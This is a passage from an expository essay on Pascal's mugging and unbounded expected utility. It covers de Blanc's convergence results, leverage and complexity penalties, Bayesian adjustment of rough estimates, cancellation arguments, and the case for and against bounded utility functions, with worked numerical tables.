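- Utility is unbounded, and its size stays at or above that of some unbounded function that a program could calculate.

Under these assumptions, the sum for the expected utility of an untried input does not converge. The proof uses B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for that input. B(n) is related to the Busy Beaver numbers and grows so quickly that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen but gives the new input a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. Because of the floor on the probabilities, the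 reciprocal of this hypothesis's probability grows no faster than some computable function. The absolute value of the utility therefore exceeds that reciprocal for infinitely many n. Each time it does, the product of probability and utility is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

With a prior of this kind, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. Penalising length more severely does not help. If a designer replaced the penalty of 2^-L for a description of L bits with 2^-(2^L), a program could calculate that minimum probability too.

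*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions. If a program can find sequences that guarantee ever higher utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, and if a program can also find sequences that guarantee ever lower utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent then cannot choose between policies, even if no mugger approaches it.

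LessWrong's page on the mugging warns against misreading these theorems as proof that unbounded utility is inconsistent. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid their conclusion. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, though the argument might also apply to some of those utility functions. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses or have an uncomputable utility function. Bounding utility may be simplest, but it changes the utility function rather than the probabilities.

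Convergence does not guarantee good decisions either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent with a prior over computable environments, and gives it utility functions other than the usual sum of rewards. One of these is well defined but leaves the agent with no best policy, because the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. A best policy is guaranteed only if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that sufficiently distant events barely affect it.

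### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to make the probability depend on the payoff. If one person's decision settles the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be the one who decides. Someone who doesn't yet know their place in the world should therefore give a probability of about 1/N to being that person. Yudkowsky, who calls this a leverage penalty, allows for shared responsibility. If up to ten people can share responsibility for an outcome, and up to ten decisions can settle any one person's fate, the probability is at most 100/N. The factor of 100 matters little when N is enormous, so we can use 1/N as the prior.

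The expected number of people saved is then 1/N × N = 1, whatever N is. Suppose the mugger produces evidence that is L times as likely if he is telling the truth as it is if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to L/(L + N − 1), and the expected number of people saved becomes N times that.

| People the mugger promises to save | Expected gain with no evidence | With evidence of ratio 100 | With evidence of ratio 1 billion |
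|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 91 | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | about 100 | about 999,000 |
| 10^30 | 1 | about 100 | about 1 billion |

Once N is much larger than L, the expected gain is L, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more and must offer better evidence instead. This is an attractive property. A conjuring trick would be weak evidence, since a fraud could perform it as well.

But the penalty alone does not quite meet the requirement. In the running example, the expected gain and the price are both 1 unit, so the agent is indifferent and would pay if offered any discount. Yudkowsky imagines a victim who thinks five dollars is rather a lot for one expected life, and bargains the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth of the original promise. The penalty also fails to make expected utilities converge. The agent must consider promises of N lives, N + 1 lives and so on.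 If the probability of each promise is one divided by its number of lives, each adds one expected life to an endless sum.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. A hypothesis that takes L bits to describe and lets the agent affect N people has a prior of about 2^-L × 1/N, so it contributes about 2^-L to the expected gain. If the mugger's story takes 20 bits, his offer is worth about a millionth of a life before he provides any evidence. The contributions of longer hypotheses now shrink fast enough for the total to converge. This doesn't contradict de Blanc's theorem, because the combined prior has no floor that a program could calculate. A program that could calculate such a floor could also calculate a limit on the payoff that a hypothesis of a given length can promise, which no program can do.

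Hanson's reasoning may not cover every kind of promise. Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal himself, so there is no large group of other people who depend on Pascal's decision. Yudkowsky also states the argument in terms of causes and effects rather than people, and under that version each future day might count as something the present moment controls. But if an agent cared enormously about a single small object, there would be no large number of people or events to justify the penalty. The penalty works best when value is spread across many similar things, such as lives.

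The more serious worry is that the agent may become unable to learn. The muggle in Yudkowsky's essay, named after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books, gives a prior of one in 10^(10^100) to being able to save that many lives. The mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky and points to a button that will do it. The muggle accepts that the man has strange powers, but still denies that the button will save so many people. To change his mind he would need around 10^100 bits of evidence. His senses can't deliver that much, because the chance that his neurons had spontaneously rearranged themselves to fake the evidence would always be greater than his prior.

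A few days later, a colleague at the muggle's physics institute shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit every observation. He works out that if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support around 10^(10^100) people. People alive today would then have enormous influence, since they could prevent those descendants from existing. He concludes that the equations must be false.

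The table suggests that the muggle's behaviour may not be so foolish. If the portal is a billion times more likely on the mugger's story, the expected gain from paying rises to a billion lives, so the muggle should hand over five dollars while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever, though he prefers it to ignoring the portal. The reasoning protects decisions in which the enormous payoff is at stake, because the size of the payoff compensates for the low probability, but it doesn't help with other decisions that depend on the same belief. If someone offered the muggle an even ten-dollar bet on tomorrow's dark-energy measurements, he would bet against the equations and probably lose.

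The penalty is much easier to overcome when the numbers are merely astronomical. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of them is then around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain roughly a megabit per second. Looking around a room therefore provides enough evidence, if experiences like those of people on Earth are as rare as they seem.

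For larger numbers, Yudkowsky would have the agent reconsider its prior instead of applying Bayes' rule mechanically. Someone who gave a claim odds of a quadrillion to one against, and then saw evidence of a billion to one in its favour, should suspect that the first figure was wrong. The mugger tries to exploit this by arguing that if Pascal would take the claim seriously after seeing a portal, he must already give it a far higher probability than he admits, and should pay now. Yudkowsky replies that an agent with limited computing power may discover mistakes in its prior only when surprising evidence arrives, and that imagined evidence doesn't count. A sensible person would behave this way, but a designer cannot write this behaviour down as a formula. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he has not fully specified this step and calls the overall problem wide open.

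### Correcting estimates by past experience

GiveWell, which recommends charities, met a more practical form of the problem. Some donors were multiplying rough guesses together and treating the result as a charity's expected value. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should first combine the estimate with what they already knew about how much good similar actions usually do.

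He illustrates the idea with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, so a high rating has little effect until enough reviews support it. A beer with a single five-star review scores only about 3.8, while one with a hundred scores about 4.9.

For charities and muggers, Karnofsky uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the value of the agent's actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units make this true. Someone now estimates that an action is worth m, and the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule gives each source of information a weight of one divided by its variance, so the corrected value is

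m / (1 + s^2).

If the estimate is accurate, s is small and the corrected value is close to m. But a mugger's claim is rough enough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2m, so Karnofsky sets s equal to m, which makes the corrected value m/(1 + m^2).

| Claimed value, m | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 |
| 10^30 | about 10^-30 |

Beyond m = 1, a larger promise makes the offer less valuable. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of reducing an estimate by a fixed factor. Even if an agent assumes that the mugger's claim has a 99.99% chance of being worthless, the claim is still worth 0.0001 × m, so the mugger can offset the reduction by increasing m.

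Independent confirmation raises the maximum corrected value. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from later in 2011, considers several equally rough estimates that all equal m. With K of them, the variance of the error falls from m^2 to m^2/K, and the corrected value is m/(1 + m^2/K), which peaks at √K/2 when m equals √K. The maximum is therefore 0.5 with one estimate and 5 with a hundred. The estimates must be independent, so a mugger who repeats his claim a hundred times has still provided only one.

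The result depends heavily on how quickly the error grows with the estimate, m. In comments on the follow-up, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested m/2 or √m as alternatives. With m/2, the corrected value still peaks and then falls. With √m, it is m/(1 + m), which keeps rising towards 1. If the error grew more slowly, say as the cube root of m, the corrected value would rise without limit and the mugger would win. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the true value is zero or less should stay the same however large the estimate is, which requires the error to grow in proportion to m. His assumption seems reasonable for a stranger's unsupported claim, but less so for a large estimate based on careful measurements.

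The bell curve is the other weak point, because it gives almost no probability to extreme values. The chance of a result more than 7 standard deviations above the mean is about one in 780 billion, and for 100 standard deviations it is around 10^-2,174. Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that someone with this prior could never accept that one charity was a hundred times as good as another that was already much better than average, because they would always think the evidence was more likely to be a hoax. But smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution in agriculture did vastly more good than typical projects. Shulman added that such a person could predict humanity's early end without examining any evidence. If humanity had a long and populous future, then tracking dangerous asteroids would have done an immense amount of good, and the prior gives almost no probability to that.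 This is the same mistake the muggle made about dark energy, but it occurs at much smaller numbers.

Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve over lives saved was unreasonable, and proposed one over the logarithm of lives saved instead. This gives extreme values more probability, so the claim's possible error must be larger for the correction to have the same effect. If the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the mugger's claim of 10^30 could also be wrong by about one order of magnitude, the corrected value is around 10^15. To reduce it to something ordinary, the agent must think the claim could easily be wrong by thirty orders of magnitude. Ord thought that even this distribution had too thin a tail for charities, and that it was the wrong distribution for the mugging.

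The correction fails if the prior has a heavy enough tail. Suppose the prior probability that an action is worth more than x falls as 1/√x. A very rough claim of m leaves most of the agent's probability near ordinary values, but a probability of roughly 1/√m remains on values close to m. These values add about m × 1/√m = √m to the expectation. A promise of 10^30 is then worth about 10^15, even if the estimate's error is as large as the promise. Karnofsky argued that for most common distributions a sufficiently rough estimate has a negligible effect on the prior. That is true of most of the probability, but with a heavy tail the small remainder can determine the expected value.

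A prior can discount enormous promises without ruling out large payoffs. If the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^2, an action has a prior chance of around one in 10,000 of being worth more than 100 standard units, which good evidence can easily overcome. A rough claim that an action is worth m units adds only about 1/m to its expected value, so bigger promises add less. It is hard to justify this tail over one that falls as 1/√x, because experience with ordinary actions provides little evidence about payoffs of 10^30. Karnofsky thinks people can rarely make the adjustment reasonably with an explicit formula, partly because they can always argue about which past actions to compare with, and he relies on intuition for what the formula leaves out. A donor can follow that advice more easily than a designer, who has to specify the prior.

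### Whether opposite possibilities cancel

The agent might not need such a small probability if paying and refusing were equally likely to bring the reward. Hiller and Hasan defend this answer, modeling it on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. In their dialogue, a stranger asks what would happen if Pascal kept his wallet. One of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own offer is just as outlandish. Hiller and Hasan argue that his trick is to draw attention to a remote possibility of reward for paying while Pascal overlooks the matching possibilities for refusing. Once Pascal notices them, he can ignore the remote possibilities on both sides.

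This does not allow Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. A frivolous drive has a slight chance of making climate change worse, and no comparable chance of a good outcome cancels it. The mugger also cannot make a large risk negligible by dividing it into tiny pieces. The chance that he will knock Pascal out during any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, but stepping away lowers the chance for all of those moments, so Pascal should step away.

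Hiller and Hasan also deny that the mugger's word counts in his favour. Someone who could create quadrillions of happy days would have little need for a wallet, while ordinary swindlers often want one. Suppose a being with such powers would make this request with probability one in a million, and a man without them with probability one in a thousand. Hearing the request then divides the odds that the man has powers by a thousand. This is a good reason to doubt him, but it is only another fixed factor, which he can offset by promising more.

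The two sides cancel only if they match extremely closely. In the running example, suppose the reward has a probability of about 10^-20 whether the agent pays or refuses. Paying is worth it if it raises that probability by more than 10^-30, so the two probabilities have to agree to within one part in ten billion. If the stranger promises 10^300 units, they have to agree to within one part in 10^280. The condition from the beginning of the section now applies to the difference between two probabilities instead of to a single probability.

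Yudkowsky thinks such a close match is impossible in practice without some mathematical rule that requires it. Even if the two possibilities started out exactly equal, the mugger's words would not be exactly as likely under one as under the other. Barrett objects, in the case of infinite payoffs, that it would be suspiciously convenient for all the tiny effects to cancel, and this objection applies equally well here. Hiller and Hasan answer that there may be real differences, but Pascal has no reason to think they favour paying. Their answer is persuasive for possibilities he knows nothing about, such as the wallet growing wings and landing in a sink, but less so once the mugger has made a specific promise, because Pascal then has evidence that bears on one side more than the other.

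If the evidence counts against paying, as Hiller and Hasan suggest, Pascal keeps his wallet, but his decision still depends on the enormous payoff. In the running example, if refusing raised the probability of the payoff by just 10^-23, that increase would be worth ten million units, and an expected-utility maximiser would give up nearly that much for the opportunity to refuse. The agent is right to keep the wallet, but its reason for doing so could lead it to do something ridiculous in another case.

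Balfour's version of the mugging is harder for this approach to handle because it relies on the ordinary long-term future instead of magic. Hiller and Hasan describe him as arguing that expected-utility theory would require people to base every decision, however minor, on humanity's long-term wellbeing. If the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, an action that raised the chance of that future by 10^-60 would be worth 10^20 centuries. The leverage penalty offers little protection, since ordinary experience can overcome a prior of 10^-68. Cancellation helps only where the agent has no idea which action makes that future more likely. Hiller and Hasan accept this limit on their reply, but think at least some of Balfour's risks do cancel. Balfour's mugger suggests that if expected-utility theory requires this, people should abandon it.

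## Putting a bound on utility

A designer can put a fixed ceiling on the agent's utility instead of lowering its probabilities. The agent still believes whatever its evidence supports, even if that means giving the stranger's story a probability of 10^-20, and it still maximises expected utility. But its utility rises more and more slowly as the payoff grows, and never passes the ceiling. This also works against the honest lottery, where the agent has no reason to doubt the odds.

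### Why a slower rise is not enough

Daniel Bernoulli let utility rise with the logarithm of wealth. Suppose an agent owns 1,000 units and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. In the running example, paying 1 unit lowers its utility by about 0.001, from ln 1,000 to ln 999. Winning 10^30 units would raise its utility by only about 62, so a 10^-20 chance of winning adds about 6 × 10^-19 to its expected utility. The loss is more than a quadrillion times the expected gain, so the agent refuses.

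The stranger can still succeed by promising more. He has to offer a gain in utility of about 10^17, because 10^-20 × 10^17 = 0.001. To do that, he must promise about e^(10^17) units, a number with some 43 quadrillion digits. Nobody could write it out, but he can easily name a larger one with Knuth's arrows, such as 3↑↑5, a tower of five threes.

Menger's point about larger prizes holds for every utility function with no upper bound. With logarithmic utility, for example, a St Petersburg game with prizes of e^2, e^4, e^8 units and so on has infinite expected utility, because the prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on.

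The logarithm also handles losses badly. Owning nothing has a utility of minus infinity, so a mugger doesn't need to name a large number. If he threatens to take everything the agent owns, an agent with 1,000 units will hand over 999 of them to remove the risk, provided it gives the threat any positive probability.

### A ceiling, and the price it sets

A simple function with a ceiling is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k),

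where x is the payoff and k is a scale that the designer chooses. Getting nothing has a utility of 0, a payoff of k has a utility of about 0.63, and a payoff of 10k has a utility of about 0.99995. Utility never quite reaches 1, so a larger payoff is always better than a smaller one. For payoffs much smaller than k, utility is close to x/k, and the agent treats everyday gambles almost at face value.

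Now suppose a stranger asks for c units and offers a probability p of some payoff, however large. If the agent refuses, its utility is 0. If it pays and wins, its utility is less than 1. If it pays and loses, its utility is 1 − e^(c/k), which is negative. The expected utility of paying is therefore less than

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 − e^(c/k)) = 1 − (1 − p) × e^(c/k).

This is positive only if

p > 1 − e^(−c/k).

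This condition does not depend on the size of the promised payoff. For a price of 1 unit, the agent pays only if the probability is above about 0.001 when k = 1,000, or above about 10^-12 when k = 10^12. The same condition applies even if the promised payoff is infinite, since the designer can give an infinite payoff a utility of 1.

When the price c is small compared with k, the break-even probability is close to c/k. The agent will therefore pay at most about p × k for a small probability p of any prize, however large. The bound also makes the agent's price for the St Petersburg game finite, and an agent with k = 1,000 would pay about 10 units to play.

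Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that an agent with bounded utility will still pay a mugger something for any promise, because even a tiny chance of reaching the bound has some value. With a bound of k = 10^12, a probability of 10^-20 is worth up to 10^-8 units of utility. She notes that the bound limits the damage from a single offer but might not protect an agent whose mugger keeps coming back.

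### Choosing the scale

The value of k determines which long shots the agent turns down. The table shows what an agent with this exponential function does when each offer costs 1 unit.

| k | Lowest probability at which it pays 1 unit | 10^-6 chance of 10^9 units | 10^-14 chance of 10^18 units | 10^-20 chance of 10^30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | about 10^-3 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
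| 10^12 | about 10^-12 | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| 10^16 | about 10^-16 | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| 10^21 | about 10^-21 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

A scale of 1,000 is far too small for most purposes. An agent with that scale turns down a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units, even though someone who took many such chances would get back, on average, a thousand times what they gave up. A research funder with this scale would never support an unlikely cure. A scale of 10^21 is too large, because the agent accepts the running example. *Tiny probabilities of great value* warns more generally that an agent with bounded utility can still make choices that seem fanatical if the ceiling is very high.

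The designer can work out the acceptable range for the scale, k, from examples. For each long shot that the agent ought to accept, the designer divides what the agent would give up by the probability of the payoff. The scale has to be larger than the largest result. The designer then does the same for the offers the agent ought to refuse, whose payoffs can grow without limit, and the scale has to be smaller than the smallest of those results. In Kaczmarek's pair of cases, suppose that snow in Los Angeles has a probability of one in a million, and the spell is 500 million times less likely. If the agent's pocket change is worth 1 unit and the children's lives are worth trillions, any k between about 10^6 and 5 × 10^14 makes the agent accept the warlord's offer and refuse the mugger's.

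Sometimes the range is empty. If the warlord asks for a hundred heads in a row, the probability is about 10^-30, so an agent would need a k above 10^30 to accept her offer, and it would then accept the running example too. The ceiling is the same whatever makes a possibility improbable, so it cannot lead an agent to favour an honest long shot over a more probable piece of magic when both have enormous payoffs.

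A ceiling is also weak protection against a swindler with a fairly believable story. If the agent assigns the story a probability of one in a million and k is 10^12, it will sacrifice up to a million units. A designer who wants to keep k large enough for ambitious research therefore still needs the agent to assign sensible probabilities.

### Threats, and the need for a floor

The exponential function has no lower limit, so it makes an agent more vulnerable to threats than taking payoffs at face value would. Suppose k = 1,000 and the agent assigns a probability of 10^-20 to the stranger carrying out a threat to destroy units unless the agent hands over 1 unit. An agent that took payoffs at face value would comply only if the stranger threatened to destroy more than 10^20 units. The agent with the exponential function complies if he threatens to destroy about 39,000. The function flattens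 out for gains but gets steeper for losses, with each further loss of k units multiplying the slope by about 2.7.

The agent shows the same fault when protecting itself against ordinary risks. A one-in-10,000 risk of a fire that would cost 20,000 units carries an average loss of 2 units. With k = 1,000, the agent would pay nearly 10,800 units for a smoke alarm that removed the risk.

To resist threats, the function needs a floor as well as a ceiling. One that has both is

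u(x) = x / (k + |x|),

where |x| is the size of x without its sign. Its values lie between −1 and 1. If the agent can remove a threat by paying c, the payment costs it c/(k + c) in utility, while the threatened harm can never cost more than 1. So it pays only if the probability of the harm is above c/(k + c), however terrible the harm. For promises, the limit is c/(k + 2c), which is nearly the same when c is small.

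With k = 1,000, though, the agent refuses to pay even 1 unit for the smoke alarm. The fire would lower its utility by about 0.95, but a one-in-10,000 chance of fire lowers its expected utility by less than a tenth as much as paying 1 unit would. The scale k has to be much larger than any ordinary loss. With k = 10^12, both functions correctly value the alarm at about 2 units.

A floor has a more troubling effect on large harms. If the floor is −1 and losing k units for certain has a utility of −0.5, a 40% chance of losing any amount has an expected utility no worse than −0.4, so the agent prefers it. If the units are lives and k is ten billion, the agent would rather take a 40% risk of losing 10^50 lives than lose ten billion for certain. Beckstead and Thomas consider such risk-seeking about very bad outcomes especially implausible. In Kosonen's coin-toss example, one prospect could be better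 than another despite creating vastly more unhappy lives on heads, so long as it also gave one more person a lollipop on tails.

The designer can set the lower bound on utility much further from zero than the upper bound, so that the agent still cares how bad a disaster is at larger scales. But if the lower bound is a million times further from zero, threats start to work at probabilities a million times lower. No lower bound makes an agent both immune to threats of unlimited harm and fully sensitive to the amount of harm.

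### The argument from the axioms

There is an argument for bounding utility that doesn't depend on the bound saving the agent's money. The usual justification for maximising expected utility comes from axioms, simple conditions on preferences that together imply the rule. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known set. One of their axioms, Continuity, applies when A is better than B and B is better than C. It requires that some gamble between A and C be better than B and another be worse. This rules out any outcome so good that every chance of it, however small, beats a merely decent alternative.

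Kosonen shows why this rules out unbounded utility. If utility has no upper bound, there is a sequence of outcomes in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. Let A be a St Petersburg game with these outcomes as its prizes, so that its expected utility is infinite. Let B be an ordinary good outcome and C a slightly worse one. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be worse than B. But any positive probability of getting A makes the expected utility infinite, so every such gamble is better than B. A similar argument shows that utility must also have a lower bound.

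Leonard Savage derived expected utility in a different way in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started with an agent's preferences between acts whose results depend on facts the agent does not know, and derived both its probabilities and its utilities from those preferences. Fishburn proved in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) that Savage's postulates also imply that utility is bounded. The last of the seven postulates is important to this result. It requires, roughly, that an act at least as good as every possible result of a second act is also at least as good as the second act itself.

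Principles of this kind conflict with unbounded utility in the St Petersburg game. An agent that values each payoff at its stated amount prefers this game to any finite payoff. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares it with a second game that always pays one unit more. Because the original game is better than every payoff the second can give, a principle like Savage's makes it at least as good as the second game, although the second is plainly better. Beckstead and Thomas credit the economist Peter Hammond with using similar dominance principles in 1998 to rule out unbounded utility functions.

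These results help explain why Barrett, who rejects bounded utility, still calls it the orthodox reply to fanaticism, citing Kenneth Arrow and James Joyce. But they depend on applying the axioms to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with unbounded utility if every gamble has finitely many outcomes, and the running example has only two. Still, a designer can't be sure of avoiding infinite gambles, because an agent that takes every possible promise seriously already faces one.

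Someone convinced that every life counts equally can instead conclude that the axioms are too strong. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (Wakker, 1993) extended Savage's theory to unbounded utility functions. A theory can allow such functions by leaving gambles with infinite expected utility unranked, but the agent then needs some other way to choose when it faces one.

Even if the axioms are right, they support having a bound on utility but don't determine its size, so the designer needs other reasons for the choice of k. An agent that took gains and losses at face value up to 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, and ignored anything beyond that, would satisfy all the axioms and still give Yudkowsky's mugger his five dollars.

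### Bounded value and bounded utility

The ceiling can mean two things. It might reflect a limit on how good things can be, so that after enough happy lives another one adds almost nothing to the value of the world. Or value might have no limit, and the ceiling might reflect how the agent weighs value when the outcome is uncertain. Both interpretations lead to the same choices if the utility function is the same, but they face different objections.

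A limit on value gives a natural reason to refuse one of the devil's tickets. If 10^13 years of happy life are already nearly as good as a life can be, ten times as many years are hardly better and not worth an extra 0.1% risk. But the limit is hard to believe in. Barrett finds it morally arbitrary to count a happy life for less because of how many there already are. Beckstead and Thomas add that most alternatives to utilitarianism don't limit value either, including those that give priority to the worst off or value equality.

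Bounding utility but not value avoids saying that some lives matter less. The agent can agree that 10^14 lives are ten times as valuable as 10^13, and always choose the larger number when both are certain, but it won't accept much risk to get it. This is an extreme form of risk aversion, because ordinary risk aversion is compatible with a utility function that grows ever more slowly but has no upper bound. Barrett questions whether bounding utility removes the arbitrariness or only moves it, since lives added to an already large total still have less influence on the agent's choices.

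The distinction also assumes that value can be measured apart from choices under risk. The philosopher John Broome, whose view Kosonen discusses, suggests that our idea of how much better one outcome is than another may come from how we weigh outcomes when we are uncertain. If 10^14 lives are ten times as valuable as 10^13 only in the sense that a tenth of the chance of saving them is just as good, then an agent that rejects this trade-off must also deny that they are ten times as valuable. Anyone who defends the utility function as an attitude to risk has to settle this question, although a designer can build the function without doing so.

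### Gambles close to the ceiling

A ceiling on utility affects gambles with large payoffs whether or not their probabilities are small. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a fair coin. In option A, heads gives 10^10 years of happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. In option B, heads gives 10^80 years of happy life and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the additional years add less utility than the extra second of misery subtracts, so A has the higher expected utility. Hardly anyone would prefer A, and the 50-50 odds are too familiar to confuse them.

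Barrett raises a similar objection with a case called Likely Utopia. A donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research seems clearly better, but if saving 1,000 lives would bring the world close enough to the utility ceiling, a rule with bounded utility favours saving them. He concludes that a ceiling is the wrong tool, because it can lead us to reject enormous payoffs even when they are likely.

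His other case is harder to dismiss. Someone is almost certain that the world is big and contains 10^10 lives, but there is a probability of 10^-18 that it is small and contains only their own. They can choose between two options:

| | Big world (probability 1 − 10^-18) | Small world (probability 10^-18) |
|---|---|---|
| Big if Big | 10^60 more lives | no change |
| Small if Small | no change | 1 more life |

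If 10^10 lives are close enough to the ceiling, the 10^60 additional lives add very little utility in the big world, while utility in the small world can still rise substantially. The rule then prefers Small if Small, which offers a minute chance of a minute gain, to an almost certain and enormous gain. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical. A fanatical agent at least gets a large payoff if its long shot succeeds.

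How close to the ceiling these objections apply depends on the function. The next table gives the scale below which each function chooses the answer that seems wrong. The first case is measured in years and the others in lives. The table assumes that a second of misery is as bad as a second of happy life is good, and that Likely Utopia starts from a total of zero.

| Case | Exponential function, 1 − e^(−x/k) | Two-sided function, x/(k + \|x\|) |
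|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | k below about 270 million years | k below about 18 years |
| Likely Utopia | k below about 434 lives | k below about 111 lives |
| Big if Big against Small if Small | k below about 166 million lives | never |

With k = 10^12, neither function gives the wrong answer in any of the cases. The two-sided function does better because it approaches its upper bound slowly. After 10^10 years it is still noticeably below its bound, whereas an exponential function with a small scale has practically reached its own.

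Likely Utopia also depends less on how much good the world already contains than Barrett suggests. If the world is near the ceiling, the 10^27 lives add little utility, but so do the 1,000. The rule ranks the 1,000 higher only if they cover more than 90% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. With the exponential function, they cover the same fraction of that distance from any starting point, and with the two-sided function, they cover a smaller fraction in a better world. The case is strongest as an objection to a flat ceiling like Cramer's. If the world is exactly 1,000 lives short of such a ceiling, the certain option reaches it and the research can do no better.

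A critic can bring back the wrong answers by raising the numbers. With k = 10^12, the exponential function again ranks option A higher in the coin toss once heads gives at least 4.5 × 10^13 years, and the two-sided function does so from about 3 × 10^31 years. Small if Small wins again if the big world already contains 7 × 10^13 lives for the exponential function, or 10^42 for the two-sided one. Every bounded function has such a point. A defender can reasonably answer that nobody has trustworthy intuitions about a world with 10^42 people, and defenders of fanaticism say the same about their own large numbers. This answer is weaker for the exponential function, since 7 × 10^13 is only several thousand times the world's present population.

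The disadvantage of the slower function is that its verdicts depend on how much value already exists. If x is the total value in the world, and the world already contains b units, an agent using the two-sided function will give up c units for any probability above c/(k + b), provided the promised payoff is large enough. With k = 10^12 and b = 10^21, the agent accepts the offer in the running example. The exponential function's break-even probability is the same however much value is already certain to exist. Measuring x by the difference that the agent makes would remove the two-sided function's dependence on existing value, and would also make Big if Big the better option, but counting only differences raises other problems.

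Beckstead and Thomas describe a more realistic version of Barrett's second case, which they call Lingering Doubt. The people of a utopia have good historical evidence that past generations lived equally well, but they cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a miserable past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the history is true. Another would give similar benefits to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. With bounded utility, the second policy may rank higher. The benefits to everyone hardly count if the history is true, because utility is then already near its ceiling, but a miserable past would put utility further below the ceiling and make helping a few people count for much more.

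Lingering Doubt is a problem for anyone who uses a ceiling to keep improbable stories from controlling decisions. The agent ignores a stranger with a fantastic promise, but it may pay close attention to a conspiracy theory because the theory makes the world look worse. A large scale reduces this effect without removing it. The scale would have to be large compared with all the value the agent thinks might exist, including past value, and it may then be too large to keep the agent from giving in to the stranger.

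### Choices that are worse for everyone they affect

Another problem arises when the payoff is the total well-being of many people. Kosonen proves that a rule that applies a bounded utility function to this total must sometimes violate a principle economists call ex ante Pareto. Under this principle, which seems obvious, one option is better overall than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. "Ex ante" means that the principle compares people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

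The simplest violation involves one person, Alice. Suppose a prospect is better for her whenever it gives her more expected well-being. She can have 1,000 units for certain, or an even chance of 2,100 units or nothing. The gamble is better for her, because its expectation is 1,050 units. But with the exponential function and k = 1,000, the certain option has a utility of 0.63 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.44. The certain option therefore ranks higher under the rule, although it is worse for Alice and affects nobody else.

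A defender might answer that Alice's own good should reflect the same aversion to risk, so that the rule would evaluate her prospects exactly as she does and there would be no conflict. Kosonen therefore adds other people. Suppose Alice can take a gamble on a coin toss that gives her 3 more units of well-being on heads and takes away 1 on tails. She would gladly accept it even if she judged her own prospects by the same exponential function. Whether or not she takes the gamble, the same toss will give a large group of other people 10,000 units in total on heads and none on tails. With k = 1,000, an extra unit of well-being counts about 22,000 times less on heads than on tails, because the total on heads is so close to the ceiling. The 3 units Alice might gain therefore matter far less than the 1 she might lose, and the rule declines the gamble on her behalf, even though declining benefits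 nobody and deprives her of a good opportunity.

Choosing a different utility function doesn't help, as long as it has both a ceiling and a floor. Consider a gamble that raises or lowers Alice's well-being by 1 unit with equal probability. If the rule ranked this gamble at least as high as declining it, however well off other people were, each unit added to total well-being would have to raise utility by at least as much as the one before, and enough units would push utility past any ceiling. If the rule always ranked declining at least as high, each unit taken away would have to lower utility by at least as much as the one before, and enough of them would push utility below any floor. So the rule must rank the gamble below declining at some totals and above it at others. Other people's well-being can change the total without changing how good the gamble is for Alice, so at some totals the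 rule's ranking doesn't match how the two options compare for her.

This conflict comes from Harsanyi's theorem, which also ruled out a mixture of timid and fanatical rules. If each person's good and the overall good both follow expected utility, and the overall ranking respects ex ante Pareto, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on how many people there might be, the sum is unbounded. A utilitarian who adopts a bound must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and with it what many regard as one of the best arguments for utilitarianism.

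Ranking worlds by average well-being would avoid the problem, since an average is bounded if each person's utility is. But Kosonen notes that, under average utilitarianism, it can be better to add miserable people than to add a larger number of moderately happy ones, if the larger group would lower the average more. That seems worse than the original violation.

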